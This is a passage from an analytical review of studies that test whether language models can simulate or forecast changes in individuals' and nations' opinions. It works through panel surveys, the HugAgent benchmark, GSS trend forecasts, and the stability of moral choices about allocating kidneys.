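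Forecasting change requires detail about a person's earlier answers. If the model is given only a summary that Anna opposes assisted dying, it can't determine whether she answered 1, 2 or 3 on the seven-point scale. The profiles in the Dutch study probably lose detail in the same way, because the instructions for writing them asked for general tendencies rather than individual answers.

### Simulating change from wave to wave

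Of these studies, *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of change. It simulated 100 members of Understanding Society, a British panel survey, who had taken part in all 15 selected waves. It predicted each person's answers to questions asked in every wave, and checked whether the simulated answers changed from wave to wave as people's answers do.

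LifeMem is a system designed to stop models from treating everyone in a demographic group alike. It keeps a record of each person's life events, taken from their survey answers, and adds the five most relevant events to the prompt when the model has to answer a question. Older events count for less, and one from ten waves ago has about a third of the weight of an equally relevant event from the current wave. LifeMem also trains a small add-on to the model for each person, called a LoRA adapter, and updates it after every wave. The adapter lets a person's history influence the answers even when the prompt leaves most of it out.

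To score change, Wang and colleagues measured how often people went from each answer to each other answer between consecutive waves. They did the same for the simulated people and calculated how much the two distributions differed. A score of zero would mean the distributions were identical.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
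| Random events instead of the person's own | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.347 |
| The person's full history in the prompt | 0.363 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| LifeMem | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.306 |

LifeMem did best with every model, although with Ministral its advantage over the three alternatives shown here could be due to chance. The comparison with random events suggests that a person's own history helps the model produce realistic patterns of change. Still, the improvements were small compared with the remaining distance.

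Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could identify who had changed. In the imaginary country where 100 supporters of assisted dying became opponents and 100 opponents became supporters, a simulation would score perfectly if it moved any 100 people in each direction. Choosing them at random would identify only about 20 of the 100 real switchers on each side. A simulation can also improve its score by reproducing response noise, which probably accounts for many of the differences between neighboring waves.

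This study differs from a backtest in two other ways. First, to prevent leakage, Wang and colleagues excluded all answers to the target questions from the model's evidence, including the person's earlier answers. They also didn't compare LifeMem with a method that simply repeats the person's last answer. Second, the model received life events up to and including the wave it was predicting. If Anna reported her divorce in the same interview as her view on assisted dying, the model's evidence for predicting that view would include the divorce. The divorce may help explain a change in her view, but a forecast made before the interview couldn't have used her report of it.

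Another problem with long panels is that questions change or disappear over the years. In *Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction (Student Abstract)*, Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues (2026) worked on this with 15 waves of vaccination surveys. They used a language model to represent each question's meaning as a list of numbers, so that a second program could fill in missing answers even when the questionnaire had changed. This might let a backtest use more of a panel's history, but the filled-in answers should be used only as evidence, not as prediction targets.

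With fairly few alterations, the British study could test predictions of individual change. Researchers would end the record of events several waves before the last one, include people's earlier answers to the target questions, and compare each person's predicted change with their actual change. They would also need far more than 100 people. LifeMem took 2.63 seconds to update one person's adapter for one wave, so 10,000 people over 15 waves would take about 110 hours on a single graphics processor. It might be harder to find 10,000 people who had answered in every wave.

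## Predicting who will change their mind

A simulation could get a perfect score on Wang and colleagues' test while changing the wrong people's answers. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) scored predictions of change one person at a time, though the changes took place over minutes instead of years. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, and Li and colleagues presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026.

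### A new condition and a new rating

The participants answered questionnaires about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (whether to allow taller apartment buildings in their neighborhood). They rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10 and how much various reasons mattered to them from 1 to 5. They then read about a new condition, such as a 10–15% fall in rents after the city allowed more building, and gave new ratings. Later, a chatbot interviewed them about their views. Li and colleagues started with more than 120 people and kept 54, after removing those whose interviews were too short, too repetitive or mostly complaints about the task.

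This produced 356 items about people's present beliefs and 1,386 about how a new condition would alter their ratings. In one example, a participant had told the chatbot that safety was the priority and that people would oppose a system they couldn't trust. The model received these answers and had to predict how the person would rate surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. The person answered 8, and rated privacy 4 and freedom 1 as reasons.

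A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. Here, any rating from 6 to 10 would be correct, and so would a 3, 4 or 5 for privacy.

The participants were only imagining the new conditions. Someone who says she would support taller buildings if rents fell may have thought so all along, in which case her new rating is not a change of mind. She may also be wrong about how she would react to a real fall in rents. Because the interviews came after the questionnaire, the model's evidence is more recent than the answers it predicts. The chatbot never revealed the updated ratings, but a person who had just answered a question about rents might bring up rents in the interview.

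### How well the models did

| | Present beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| People's own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Majority answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on updates, closing 38% of the gap between the majority answer and the retest. The best model on present beliefs scored 77.6% and closed 62% of the corresponding gap. Predicting how people would respond to a new condition was therefore harder than predicting what they already thought.

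Eighteen participants answered again after two weeks, and Li and colleagues based the retest figures on only 13 of them. Even with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the retest on updates runs from 80.9% to 90.4%, and no model's interval goes above 72.7%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The generous margins also raise every model's score. When Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 27.4%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 35.7%. They don't report a baseline that simply repeats each person's last answer, so a model could score well on updates by predicting that people will barely change their answers.

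### Whether a rating changes, and which way

Li and colleagues measure change separately, in two parts. Change detection is the share of cases in which the model correctly predicts whether the rating will move. Direction inference is the share of cases in which the real and predicted ratings moved the same way, counting only cases where both moved. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49.4% for detection and 88.9% for direction. In the retest, people scored 80.0% and 96.7%.

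GPT-4o was about as accurate as a coin flip at detecting whether people would change their rating. Predicting the same outcome for everyone could do as well, since either "everyone changes" or "nobody changes" must be right at least half the time. Qwen2.5-32B scored only 33.2%, so reversing all its predictions would have about doubled its score. A model can do this badly if most people change their rating and it predicts that hardly anyone will, which fits Li and colleagues' description of the models as "change-averse". GPT-4o did better on surveillance, where it detected change correctly 65.8% of the time.

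The 88.9% figure for direction is less impressive than it looks. It leaves out every person whose change GPT-4o missed, and those may have been the harder cases. It also seems to rest on very few answers. Li and colleagues don't give the counts, but their percentages fit a set of about 47 healthcare items, and eight right out of nine, or 16 out of 18, would give 88.9%.

The direction of a change is often predictable from the new condition alone. If burglaries fall after a city installs cameras, most people who change their rating will become more supportive, and a model can predict this without any information about them. Li and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, with 70% of the weight on direction. Across the three topics, GPT-4o scored 75.6% when given only people's demographics and 82.3% when also given their interviews. Most of its success with direction therefore didn't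 depend on what people said in their interviews.

### Which parts of an interview helped

GPT-4o predicted belief updates no better with a person's full interview (63.1% accuracy) than with five of their interview answers (64.2%). Its accuracy in predicting present beliefs rose from 71.7% with five answers to 74.7% with the full interview.

The useful evidence tended to come early in the interviews. Li and colleagues ran an experiment with 23 people's interviews about surveillance. When they replaced everything after the first seven answers with unrelated exchanges about the weather, a Qwen model predicted changes in people's views as well as before. When they removed the first seven answers and kept the rest, its accuracy fell sharply.

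They also tried giving GPT-4o the wrong interview:

| What GPT-4o received | Present beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's own interview on the topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

The whole gain disappeared when the model was given another person's interview, so the model was using what the individual had said. Most of the gain also disappeared when the interview was about another topic. A panel survey with few questions about assisted dying may therefore help little in predicting how Anna will react to a new argument about it, even if it covers many of her other opinions.

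GPT-4o's gain of 23 percentage points over its demographics-only result exaggerates how much it learned about people, because that result was worse than random guessing. It beat always guessing the most common answer by only five points. The fullest prompt also included survey answers, so some of the improvement may have come from staying close to people's earlier ratings.

### From minutes to years

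HugAgent tests only whether a model can predict someone's reaction to an event the model has been told about. A forecast made before the first of two panel waves would have to allow for events between the waves without knowing which would happen. For example, Anna's father might die, or a neighboring country might legalize assisted dying.

Durable change is also much rarer in panels than changed ratings appear to be in HugAgent. At the rate estimated earlier for the question on abortion after rape, about 16 people in 1,000 durably change their answer between two waves. A model that detected change as well as HugAgent's participants did on healthcare would identify 80% of these people but wrongly flag 20% of everyone else. Of 1,000 people, it would flag 13 who had changed and 197 who hadn't. A bias towards predicting no change hurt models in HugAgent, but it would usually help them in a panel.

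### Forecasting where public figures will move

*Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (Steel and Ruths, 2026) forecasts changes in the stances that Canadian politicians and political influencers expressed in posts on X, Instagram, TikTok and Bluesky, rather than in answers to a questionnaire. The first version of the study used 27 million posts by 4,108 people from 2022 to 2025. The results below come from the revised version, which adds posts from 2026.

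Language models first pick out the subjects of each post, such as "carbon tax implementation", and label the post as in favor, neutral or against. A statistical model then combines these labels into a position for each person, which it updates every 16 days. The position has five dimensions. Steel and Ruths interpret the main three as populist versus institutional, left versus right, and government versus opposition.

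In the last step, a neural network learns how people tend to move from each position at each date. Steel and Ruths compare this to a landscape in which people roll downhill. Two people at the same position on the same date get the same forecast, however they got there. The model can therefore predict that people with a certain mix of views will tend to become more populist, but not which of them will.

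Steel and Ruths tested the landscape on people it had not been trained on, in a period after its training data ended. For forecasts 360 days ahead, its median squared error was 33% lower than that of a forecast that nobody would move. It also beat that forecast at every shorter interval they measured.

Their appendix includes a useful formula for this kind of skill:

skill = 2ρR − R²

Here ρ (rho) measures how closely the forecast movements match the real ones in direction, much like a correlation. R is the typical size of the forecast movements divided by that of the real ones. If ρ is 0.5, forecast movements as large as the real ones (R = 1) give a skill of zero, while movements half as large give 25%. In general, skill is highest when R equals ρ, and its maximum is ρ². Forecasting smaller movements therefore improves the score when it is uncertain who will move. The formula also explains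 why the shrunken last answer in the invented panel, with a correlation of 0.32, had a skill of 10%, which is about 0.32 squared.

### Why it beat the assumption of no change

Much of the 33% probably comes from correcting noise. Steel and Ruths also tested a simple model that predicts only that people will move back towards the average position. The landscape beat this model for forecasts less than 60 days ahead but did worse over longer periods, so it has no skill at 360 days when measured against the best simple baseline.

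Public figures' positions moved towards the average, but their average distance from the center hardly changed, rising by about 3%. If the figures were really converging, their positions should have become less spread out. Regression to the mean would produce this combination, because the positions are estimates based on labels that matched a human annotator's only 76% of the time. Real but temporary departures from someone's usual position would have the same effect.

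Some of the movement lasted, so it can't all be noise. The differences between people's earlier and later posts grew with the time between them, which wouldn't happen if their positions were fixed and only the noise varied. The landscape also outperformed the simple model at short intervals, which suggests that it found real patterns in when and where people moved.

Frequent measurement made those patterns easier to find. A politician who posts every day provides far more evidence than a panel member who answers one question every two years, and thousands of such records give the model many movements to learn from. The landscape uses only a person's current position and the date, and beyond 30 days it did better than a standard method that extends each person's recent trend, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from extending trends.

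The choice of people probably mattered too. Politicians follow their parties and respond publicly to the same news, so many of them may move together, and their posts may change even if their private opinions don't. Over the whole study, the point people tended to move towards became more populist and more right-wing. Steel and Ruths compared this with a survey of the Canadian public and found no significant change in average self-reported ideology between August 2024 and December 2025. The two measures are very different, but the comparison gives little reason to expect a model of politicians' posts to predict the views of someone like Anna, who has no party line to follow.

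The short intervals matter most when applying the method to panels. If waves are two years apart, a researcher sees one movement in the time Steel and Ruths record about 45 positions. The forecast must also cover far more than the 60 days over which the landscape predicted better than the simple model. For such long periods, Steel and Ruths' results favor shrinking each person's last answer towards the average, which requires no landscape. A panel with monthly interviews would suit their method better, but it would have to run for years to record many lasting changes.

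## Forecasting national trends in values

A model might predict where a whole country's attitudes are heading even if it can't predict who will change their mind. National forecasts are much easier to test, because the test needs only the percentages that repeated cross-sections provide. A good national forecast would also help predict individual changes. An opponent of assisted dying like Anna is more likely to change sides if national support is about to rise than if it is about to fall.

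### Sixteen trends from 2010 to 2024

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, ran this test on the General Social Survey. He hopes that such forecasts could help align AI with the values people would hold in better conditions, but the test itself covers only ordinary trends. For each of 16 questions, he calculated the percentage of respondents who gave the more liberal answer. He then gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the figures up to 2010 and asked it for the 2024 figure. Eight of the results show the range:

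| Percentage giving the liberal answer on | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalizing marijuana | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Spending on health | 60 | 80 | 74 |
| Spending on racial issues | 34 | 37 | 51 |
| Abortion for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| The death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| Gun permits | 74 | 72 | 70 |
| Trust in other people | 33 | 31 | 25 |
| Political ideology | 29 | 31 | 29 |

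Across all 16 questions, the model's average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. According to the paper's text, the model predicted the right direction on 15 of the 16 questions (94%), but the paper's table marks two misses, on the death penalty and political ideology, which leaves 14 correct. Ideology stood at 29% in both years, so there was no change whose direction the model could have predicted.

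On 14 of the 16 questions, the model's forecast was within three points of the 2010 figure. The two exceptions, marijuana and health spending, account for almost half of its total improvement over the no-change forecast. Since most of the answers became more liberal, adding seven points to every 2010 figure would have done just as well as the model, with an average error of 6.4. Nobody could have known in 2010 that seven was the right number, but adding five gives an error of 6.9, which still easily beats the no-change forecast. The model's score is therefore weak evidence that it could predict which attitudes would change most. Ghenis also acknowledges that he tested only questions whose answers had changed in the past, which makes a no-change forecast easier to beat.

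Leakage may also have affected the forecasts, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have included the survey's results for most of the forecast period. For a trend that was well under way by 2018, the 14-year forecast could mostly reproduce those results. On some questions the model clearly didn't use them. It forecast that 46% of respondents would support abortion for any reason in 2024 and that 37% would want more spending on racial issues, but those shares had already reached 50% and 56% by 2018. We can't rule out that it used survey results from its training data to forecast the rise in support for legal marijuana, which was one of its two big successes.

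### The forecast that missed a reversal

Ghenis ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. Interviews for the 2024 survey began the following April, so the model can't have seen the results. He gave it six past survey results for the share of Americans who say that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all". The share rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, but the result was 54.7%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have given an error of about seven points, half the model's error.

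Any leakage should have made GPT-4o's forecast more accurate. The data in the prompt ended in 2021, but NORC, the University of Chicago research organization that runs the survey, released the 2022 results in May 2023. Acceptance was 61% in 2022, a hint that the rise had stalled. If GPT-4o's training data included these results, its forecast didn't reflect them.

The model was also too confident. When asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the result, it gave 66% to 72%. For legal marijuana, its range was 70% to 76%, but the result was 68.5%. Ghenis then collected ranges for 17 questions, again forecasting 2024 from 2021. The ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result did so for 10 of the 17 questions (59%). Simple statistical methods had a similar problem, so it isn't unique to language models.

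Ghenis widened the ranges by 21% to correct the overconfidence, because that amount worked best on the 2024 results. Only later surveys can show whether it was enough. The method can also produce impossible values, such as an 80% range of 57% to 103% for support for legal marijuana in 2050. The 17 questions from a single year are not fully independent tests, because one shift in political mood can move many answers in the same direction.

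### Whether new survey methods caused the fall

Until 2018, NORC conducted most of its interviews face to face. During the pandemic it switched to web questionnaires, with some telephone interviews. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes the mixed design NORC used in 2022. NORC randomly assigned households to be offered either a web questionnaire or an interview first, then offered the other method to those that didn't respond. About 46% of respondents answered online and 44% face to face.

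Ghenis suggests that part of the fall in acceptance may come from the change of method, because people may be more candid online about sensitive subjects, but the timing doesn't fit this well. If people admit disapproval more readily online, acceptance should have looked lowest in 2021, when there were no face-to-face interviews, yet it was highest that year. It fell six points between 2022 and 2024, although both surveys used the same design, according to NORC's *What's New in 2024*. The share of respondents offered the web first also barely changed, from 57% to 54% (codebook entry *modesequence*). Wells and colleagues report that which method came first made little difference to the 2022 results once the follow-ups were included.

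NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* lists the question on same-sex relations among those whose answers are less likely to depend on how people take the survey. The analysis could have missed a small effect, but probably not one of six or seven points.

The change of method is a bigger problem for the forecasts from 2010 to 2024. NORC thinks the question on racial spending is likely to be sensitive to the method, and wants the questions on health spending and abortion for any reason investigated further. These are three of the four questions on which Ghenis found the largest changes. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* finds that on 70% of 143 attitude questions, answers given to an interviewer were closer to the 2016–2018 results than answers given online. Some of the changes the model failed to forecast may have come from the new survey method rather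 than from a shift in public attitudes.

Ghenis's percentages also appear to be unweighted. In the raw counts for the same-sex question (*homosex* in the codebook), 1,621 of 2,611 people chose "not wrong at all" in 2021, which matches his 62%. Pollsters normally weight answers so that the sample matches the population. Without weights, a change in who responds can look like a change of opinion.

### Noise around a trend, or a change of direction

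Ghenis argues in his discussion that the fall is noise around a long upward trend, though his conclusion leaves the question open. He points out that acceptance rose by 51 points in 48 years despite earlier dips, and that the 2024 figure is still higher than any from before 2018. He also notes that 2024 was an unusually polarized election year, with gay and transgender rights a prominent issue, and expects the effect to fade as attention moves elsewhere.

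The survey's history gives this some support. By the raw counts, acceptance rose from 11% in 1973 to 16% in 1976, fell to 13% by 1988, and didn't clearly pass its 1976 level until 1993. The long rise came after that. So a trend can resume after an interruption, but this interruption lasted 17 years, longer than the period of Ghenis's first test. A forecaster who dismissed it as noise would have overestimated acceptance throughout the 1980s.

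"Noise" could also mean sampling error, which is chance variation in who was surveyed. That can't explain much of the seven-point fall from 2021, because a fall that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if about 2,000 people answered the question in 2024.

Gallup has found a similar fall, which has lasted. *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable dropped from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was 62% in May 2026, the lowest since 2016. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose acceptance fell by 21 points in four years, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Republicans also showed the largest fall in Ghenis's data, though Democrats' acceptance dropped by five points there too.

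The decline has persisted for four years in another survey, so it is not an error in one year's data. It may still be temporary, as Ghenis expects, but his argument is now a new forecast that acceptance will recover, not evidence that GPT-4o's forecast of 69% was correct.

### What a forecaster would have to say in advance

Anyone can dismiss a missed forecast as noise after seeing the result. If acceptance had reached 69% in 2024, nobody would have attributed the forecast's success to an unusual election year. Ghenis didn't preregister his analysis, and he acknowledges that he came up with his explanation of the reversal after discovering it.

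A forecast of a long-term trend can be tested fairly if the forecaster decides beforehand what would count as a failure. Suppose that in 2021 someone had predicted that the average of the 2024, 2026 and 2028 results would be above 62%. One bad year wouldn't refute this, but with 2024 at 55%, the other two results would have to average more than 65.5%. The forecaster would also need to specify the exact question, the weighting and how to handle changes of survey method. If an election year is a valid excuse for a miss, the forecaster should say so in advance and exclude election years even when the result is favorable.

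Ghenis has now made some forecasts of this kind using GPT-4o, including one that acceptance in 2030 will be 66%, with an 80% range of 57% to 75%. The 2024 result was already below that range, so acceptance has to recover by at least two points to fall within it. A single miss would be weak evidence against the method, since even perfectly calibrated 80% ranges miss one time in five. Misses on many of his questions, over several surveys, would be much stronger evidence.

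### Filling gaps in the same survey

Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) had much more success with the General Social Survey, but at a different task. The survey doesn't ask every question every year, so they estimated what people would have said in the years when a question was missing. The study's latest version covers 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021.

Their system represents each question, each person and each survey year as a list of 50 numbers. The numbers for a question come from the language model Alpaca-7B, which processes the question's wording. The system learns the numbers for people and years from the survey answers, then combines all three lists to estimate the probability that a given person agrees with a given statement. Averaging these probabilities across respondents, with survey weights, gives a national percentage.

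Each combination of a question and a year, such as same-sex marriage in 2010, has its own national result. To test the system, Kim and Lee hid all the answers for about a tenth of these combinations at a time, chosen at random, and had it estimate the results. Its average error depended on where the hidden year fell:

| Hidden year | Average error |
|---|---|
| Between years with known answers | 3.4 points |
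| Before the first known year | 4.6 points |
| After the last known year | 4.9 points |

Filling a gap between surveys is easier than forecasting because the known results on either side limit how wrong the estimate is likely to be. On the same-sex question, acceptance was 57% in 2018 and 61% in 2022. A straight line between them gives 60% for 2021, only two points below the real figure. Extending the line to 2024 gives about 63%, which is more than eight points too high.

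Even the predictions for hidden years in the last row are not true forecasts, because the system still had the answers to most other questions from the same year. If Kim and Lee hid the 2010 answers on same-sex marriage, the system could still use most of the same people's 2010 answers on subjects such as religion and politics. A forecaster working in 2008 would have none of those answers. Removing whole groups of related questions raised the average error only to 5.3 points, but the system still had people's answers on other subjects from the hidden year.

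The system also relied very little on the date. Kim and Lee found that 86% of the time, it gave a higher probability of agreement to someone who agreed than to someone who disagreed. Scrambling the numbers representing people lowered this figure to 72%, while scrambling those representing years lowered it by less than one percentage point. Like the simulations of individuals in earlier sections, the system worked mainly by recognizing what kind of person tends to agree with what kind of statement.

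A simple trend line for each question was at least as accurate overall, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8 for the system. However, a trend line needs at least two known years, and the survey had asked 60% of the questions only once. For questions with a single known year, the system's error was only 5.1 points. It did much worse on questions it had never seen, with only 17.5% of its estimates within five points of the real result.

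### Predicting how the parties would split over COVID-19

A new issue has no trend to extend, so a model has to predict people's reactions from their existing views. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2019, just before the pandemic. Leakage was impossible because the training data contained no mention of COVID-19.

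Kozlowski and colleagues wrote prompts in the voice of a committed liberal Democrat or a committed conservative Republican, briefly explained the pandemic, and had the model complete a statement of opinion. The prompts covered 49 issues, such as mask mandates and school closures, in 179 wordings. For each wording and each party, the model produced 500 answers. A second program scored whether each answer was closer in meaning to a phrase like "good idea" or to one like "bad idea". They counted a forecast as correct if the gap between the simulated liberals and conservatives had the same direction as the gap in real surveys.

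The model was right in 84% of cases. This is more impressive than it may look in hindsight, because there were good reasons to predict the opposite of what happened. Psychologists had associated conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Some liberals had long distrusted vaccines and drug companies.

But the 49 issues aren't independent tests, because a model that associates liberals with caution and government action will get most questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns right together. The prompts also said that the pandemic was one of the biggest political issues and that each topic was controversial, so the model only had to predict which side each party would take, not that the parties would divide.

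The model wrongly predicted that conservatives would fear the virus more than liberals and be more in favor of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. The simulated conservatives were often afraid because they thought the virus was a foreign bioweapon, while the simulated liberals trusted scientists and the government to deal with it. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such wrong predictions may mark points where history could have gone another way. They may equally be ordinary errors, and the study provides no way to tell which.

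If only the direction is scored, a gap of two points counts as much as a gap of forty. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives some evidence of how accurately GPT-3 predicted size. Given descriptions of real voters in the 2020 presidential election, GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote at 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among the voters themselves. It predicted the right winner but understated Joe Biden's lead by 12 points.

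### From populations to persons

Better language models may improve national forecasts faster than forecasts for individuals. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes on several tasks. In one, the models estimated how a demographic group, such as older rural women in a given country, answered the World Values Survey. In another, they predicted how a person answered a question in the 2019 wave of *Americans' Changing Lives*, a panel that has followed the same people since 1986. The models received the person's answers from earlier waves, including those to the same question.

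Larger models generally estimated group opinions better, especially for populations that are well represented in English text online. Accuracy on the panel improved more slowly with model size. This may be partly because even a small model can predict most of a person's answers from their earlier ones, and the answers that change are hard to predict. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading systems.

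A perfect national forecast can also be useless for predicting which individuals will change. Suppose a panel follows 10,000 adults, of whom 5,000 support assisted dying in 2020. A model forecasts that support will rise to 54% by 2024, and it does. To reach that figure, the model named 400 opponents who would become supporters and predicted that everybody else would stay put. In fact, people moved in both directions:

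| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who became supporters | 400 | 900 |
| Supporters who became opponents | 0 | 500 |
| Supporters in 2024 | 5,400 | 5,400 |

Suppose 160 of the 400 opponents the model predicted would become supporters did so. That is more than twice as many as it would have found by picking opponents at random, so its predictions contain some information about individuals. But it missed the other 740 new supporters and all 500 new opponents, so it identified 11% of the 1,400 people who changed sides.

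The model also wrongly predicted that 240 people would switch. In total it was wrong about 1,480 people, while the last-answer baseline was wrong only about the 1,400 who switched. The baseline would have missed the national rise completely but still predicted more individuals correctly. The model would beat the baseline on individual predictions only if more than half of the switches it predicted were correct.

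## Moral change or noise in choices about kidney patients

All the tests so far score a forecast the same way whether someone changed her answer after careful thought or because she was tired. That difference matters if we want to use the forecasts to learn about idealized reflection. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for this difference in moral choices that people made repeatedly for up to two weeks.

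Keswani and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that help decide which patients get a kidney. Developers usually train such systems on choices people make in a single session. If people choose differently a week later, the developers must decide which choices the system should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that the system should take account of "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from further reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue.

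### Sixty pairs of patients

For each question, participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should have priority for the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including their number of children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

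Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and in the two hardest, four features favored each patient. The researchers changed the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen each time so people wouldn't recognize the pairs. Nearly all the other pairs were random.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated

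response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they saw the pair

Suppose Anna completes all five sessions and so sees one pair ten times. If she chooses patient A seven times and patient B three times, her response stability is 70%. On average, participants gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs.

These percentages make the answers look less random than they are. Someone who answered by coin toss would rarely get an even split, so over three sessions they would appear to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time.

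Response stability also ignores the order of the answers:

| Anna's ten answers | Response stability |
|---|---|
| A B A A B A A A B A | 70% |
| A A A A A A A B B B | 70% |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% |

The first row looks like noise, and the other two look like changes of mind. But the first two rows get the same score, and the clearest change of mind gets the lowest possible score.

### Whether the person's rule changed

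A second measure is meant to detect changes in how people decide. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model that gives every feature a weight and predicts the choice from the weighted differences between the patients. They had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, then calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

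If Anna's two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.6.

Model stability was lower between sessions that were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but differences that grow with time are some evidence of lasting change, as with the Canadian public figures' posts.

Low model stability by itself is weaker evidence, because 60 choices aren't enough to estimate eight weights precisely. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a smaller study with up to ten sessions, by simulating a chooser who applied one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser's answers agreed on only 88–90% of pairs, compared with 80–85% for real people. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but a person with a fixed rule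 and some response noise would also score below the simulated chooser. A fairer comparison would add enough noise to the simulation to match how often real people contradict themselves within a session.

The fitted model may also be the wrong kind. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) points out that standard models often miss the shortcuts people use. Suppose Anna considers children only when both patients have waited about equally long. A logistic regression with one fixed weight per feature can't represent this rule, so the weight it gives to children will depend on which random pairs she saw, and could differ between sessions even though her rule stayed the same.

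### Close calls

Answers were least stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. They were also less stable among people who used more features and those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is related to how people think and isn't just noise.

However, noise would also make people change their answers more often on difficult choices. If Anna strongly favors patient A, a small random influence won't change her choice, but it easily could if she finds the patients nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may instead be indifferent. If Anna thinks both patients deserve the kidney equally, she can choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed her mind. Because she had to pick one, her answers can't show whether she was indifferent.

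### Simpler rules and shifting weights

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each measure. Of the 404, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse.

The 196 people with stable answers tended to simplify. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few features account for most of a person's choices:

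entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is one feature's share of the total importance, and the sum runs over all eight features. Someone who considers only years of life gained has an entropy of 0, while someone who gives all eight features equal importance has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. Entropy fell from session to session in both groups with stable answers, and the most important feature gained weight. Their rules may have become simpler, but noisy choices can make irrelevant features look important, so entropy could also fall because people applied the same rule more consistently.

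The 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models used many features throughout, and the weights on those features kept changing. They also answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the larger group may have treated each pair as a separate problem or answered more randomly.

In this group, the total shift in weights had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number. This is weaker evidence of movement than it sounds, because the total sums the squared differences between consecutive sessions and so can never fall. If Anna alternated between two rules, her total would rise with each switch, even if she ended with the rule she started with.

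Prediction errors are more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of each person's choices and tested it on others. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Noise alone could explain this gap, but it could not explain errors that grow over time. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, errors for the unstable group grew significantly in three of four cases.

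The errors also grew for the most stable group in three cases out of four, usually more slowly than for the unstable group, but faster with networks trained on the second session. So there was probably some lasting change in both groups, though the errors can't show what caused it.

### Reflection or fatigue

Keswani and colleagues give two reasons people might simplify. They may be tired and look only at the feature they care about most, in which case an AI system should arguably ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what matters to them after comparing many patients, in which case their later choices are the better guide. The researchers acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person.

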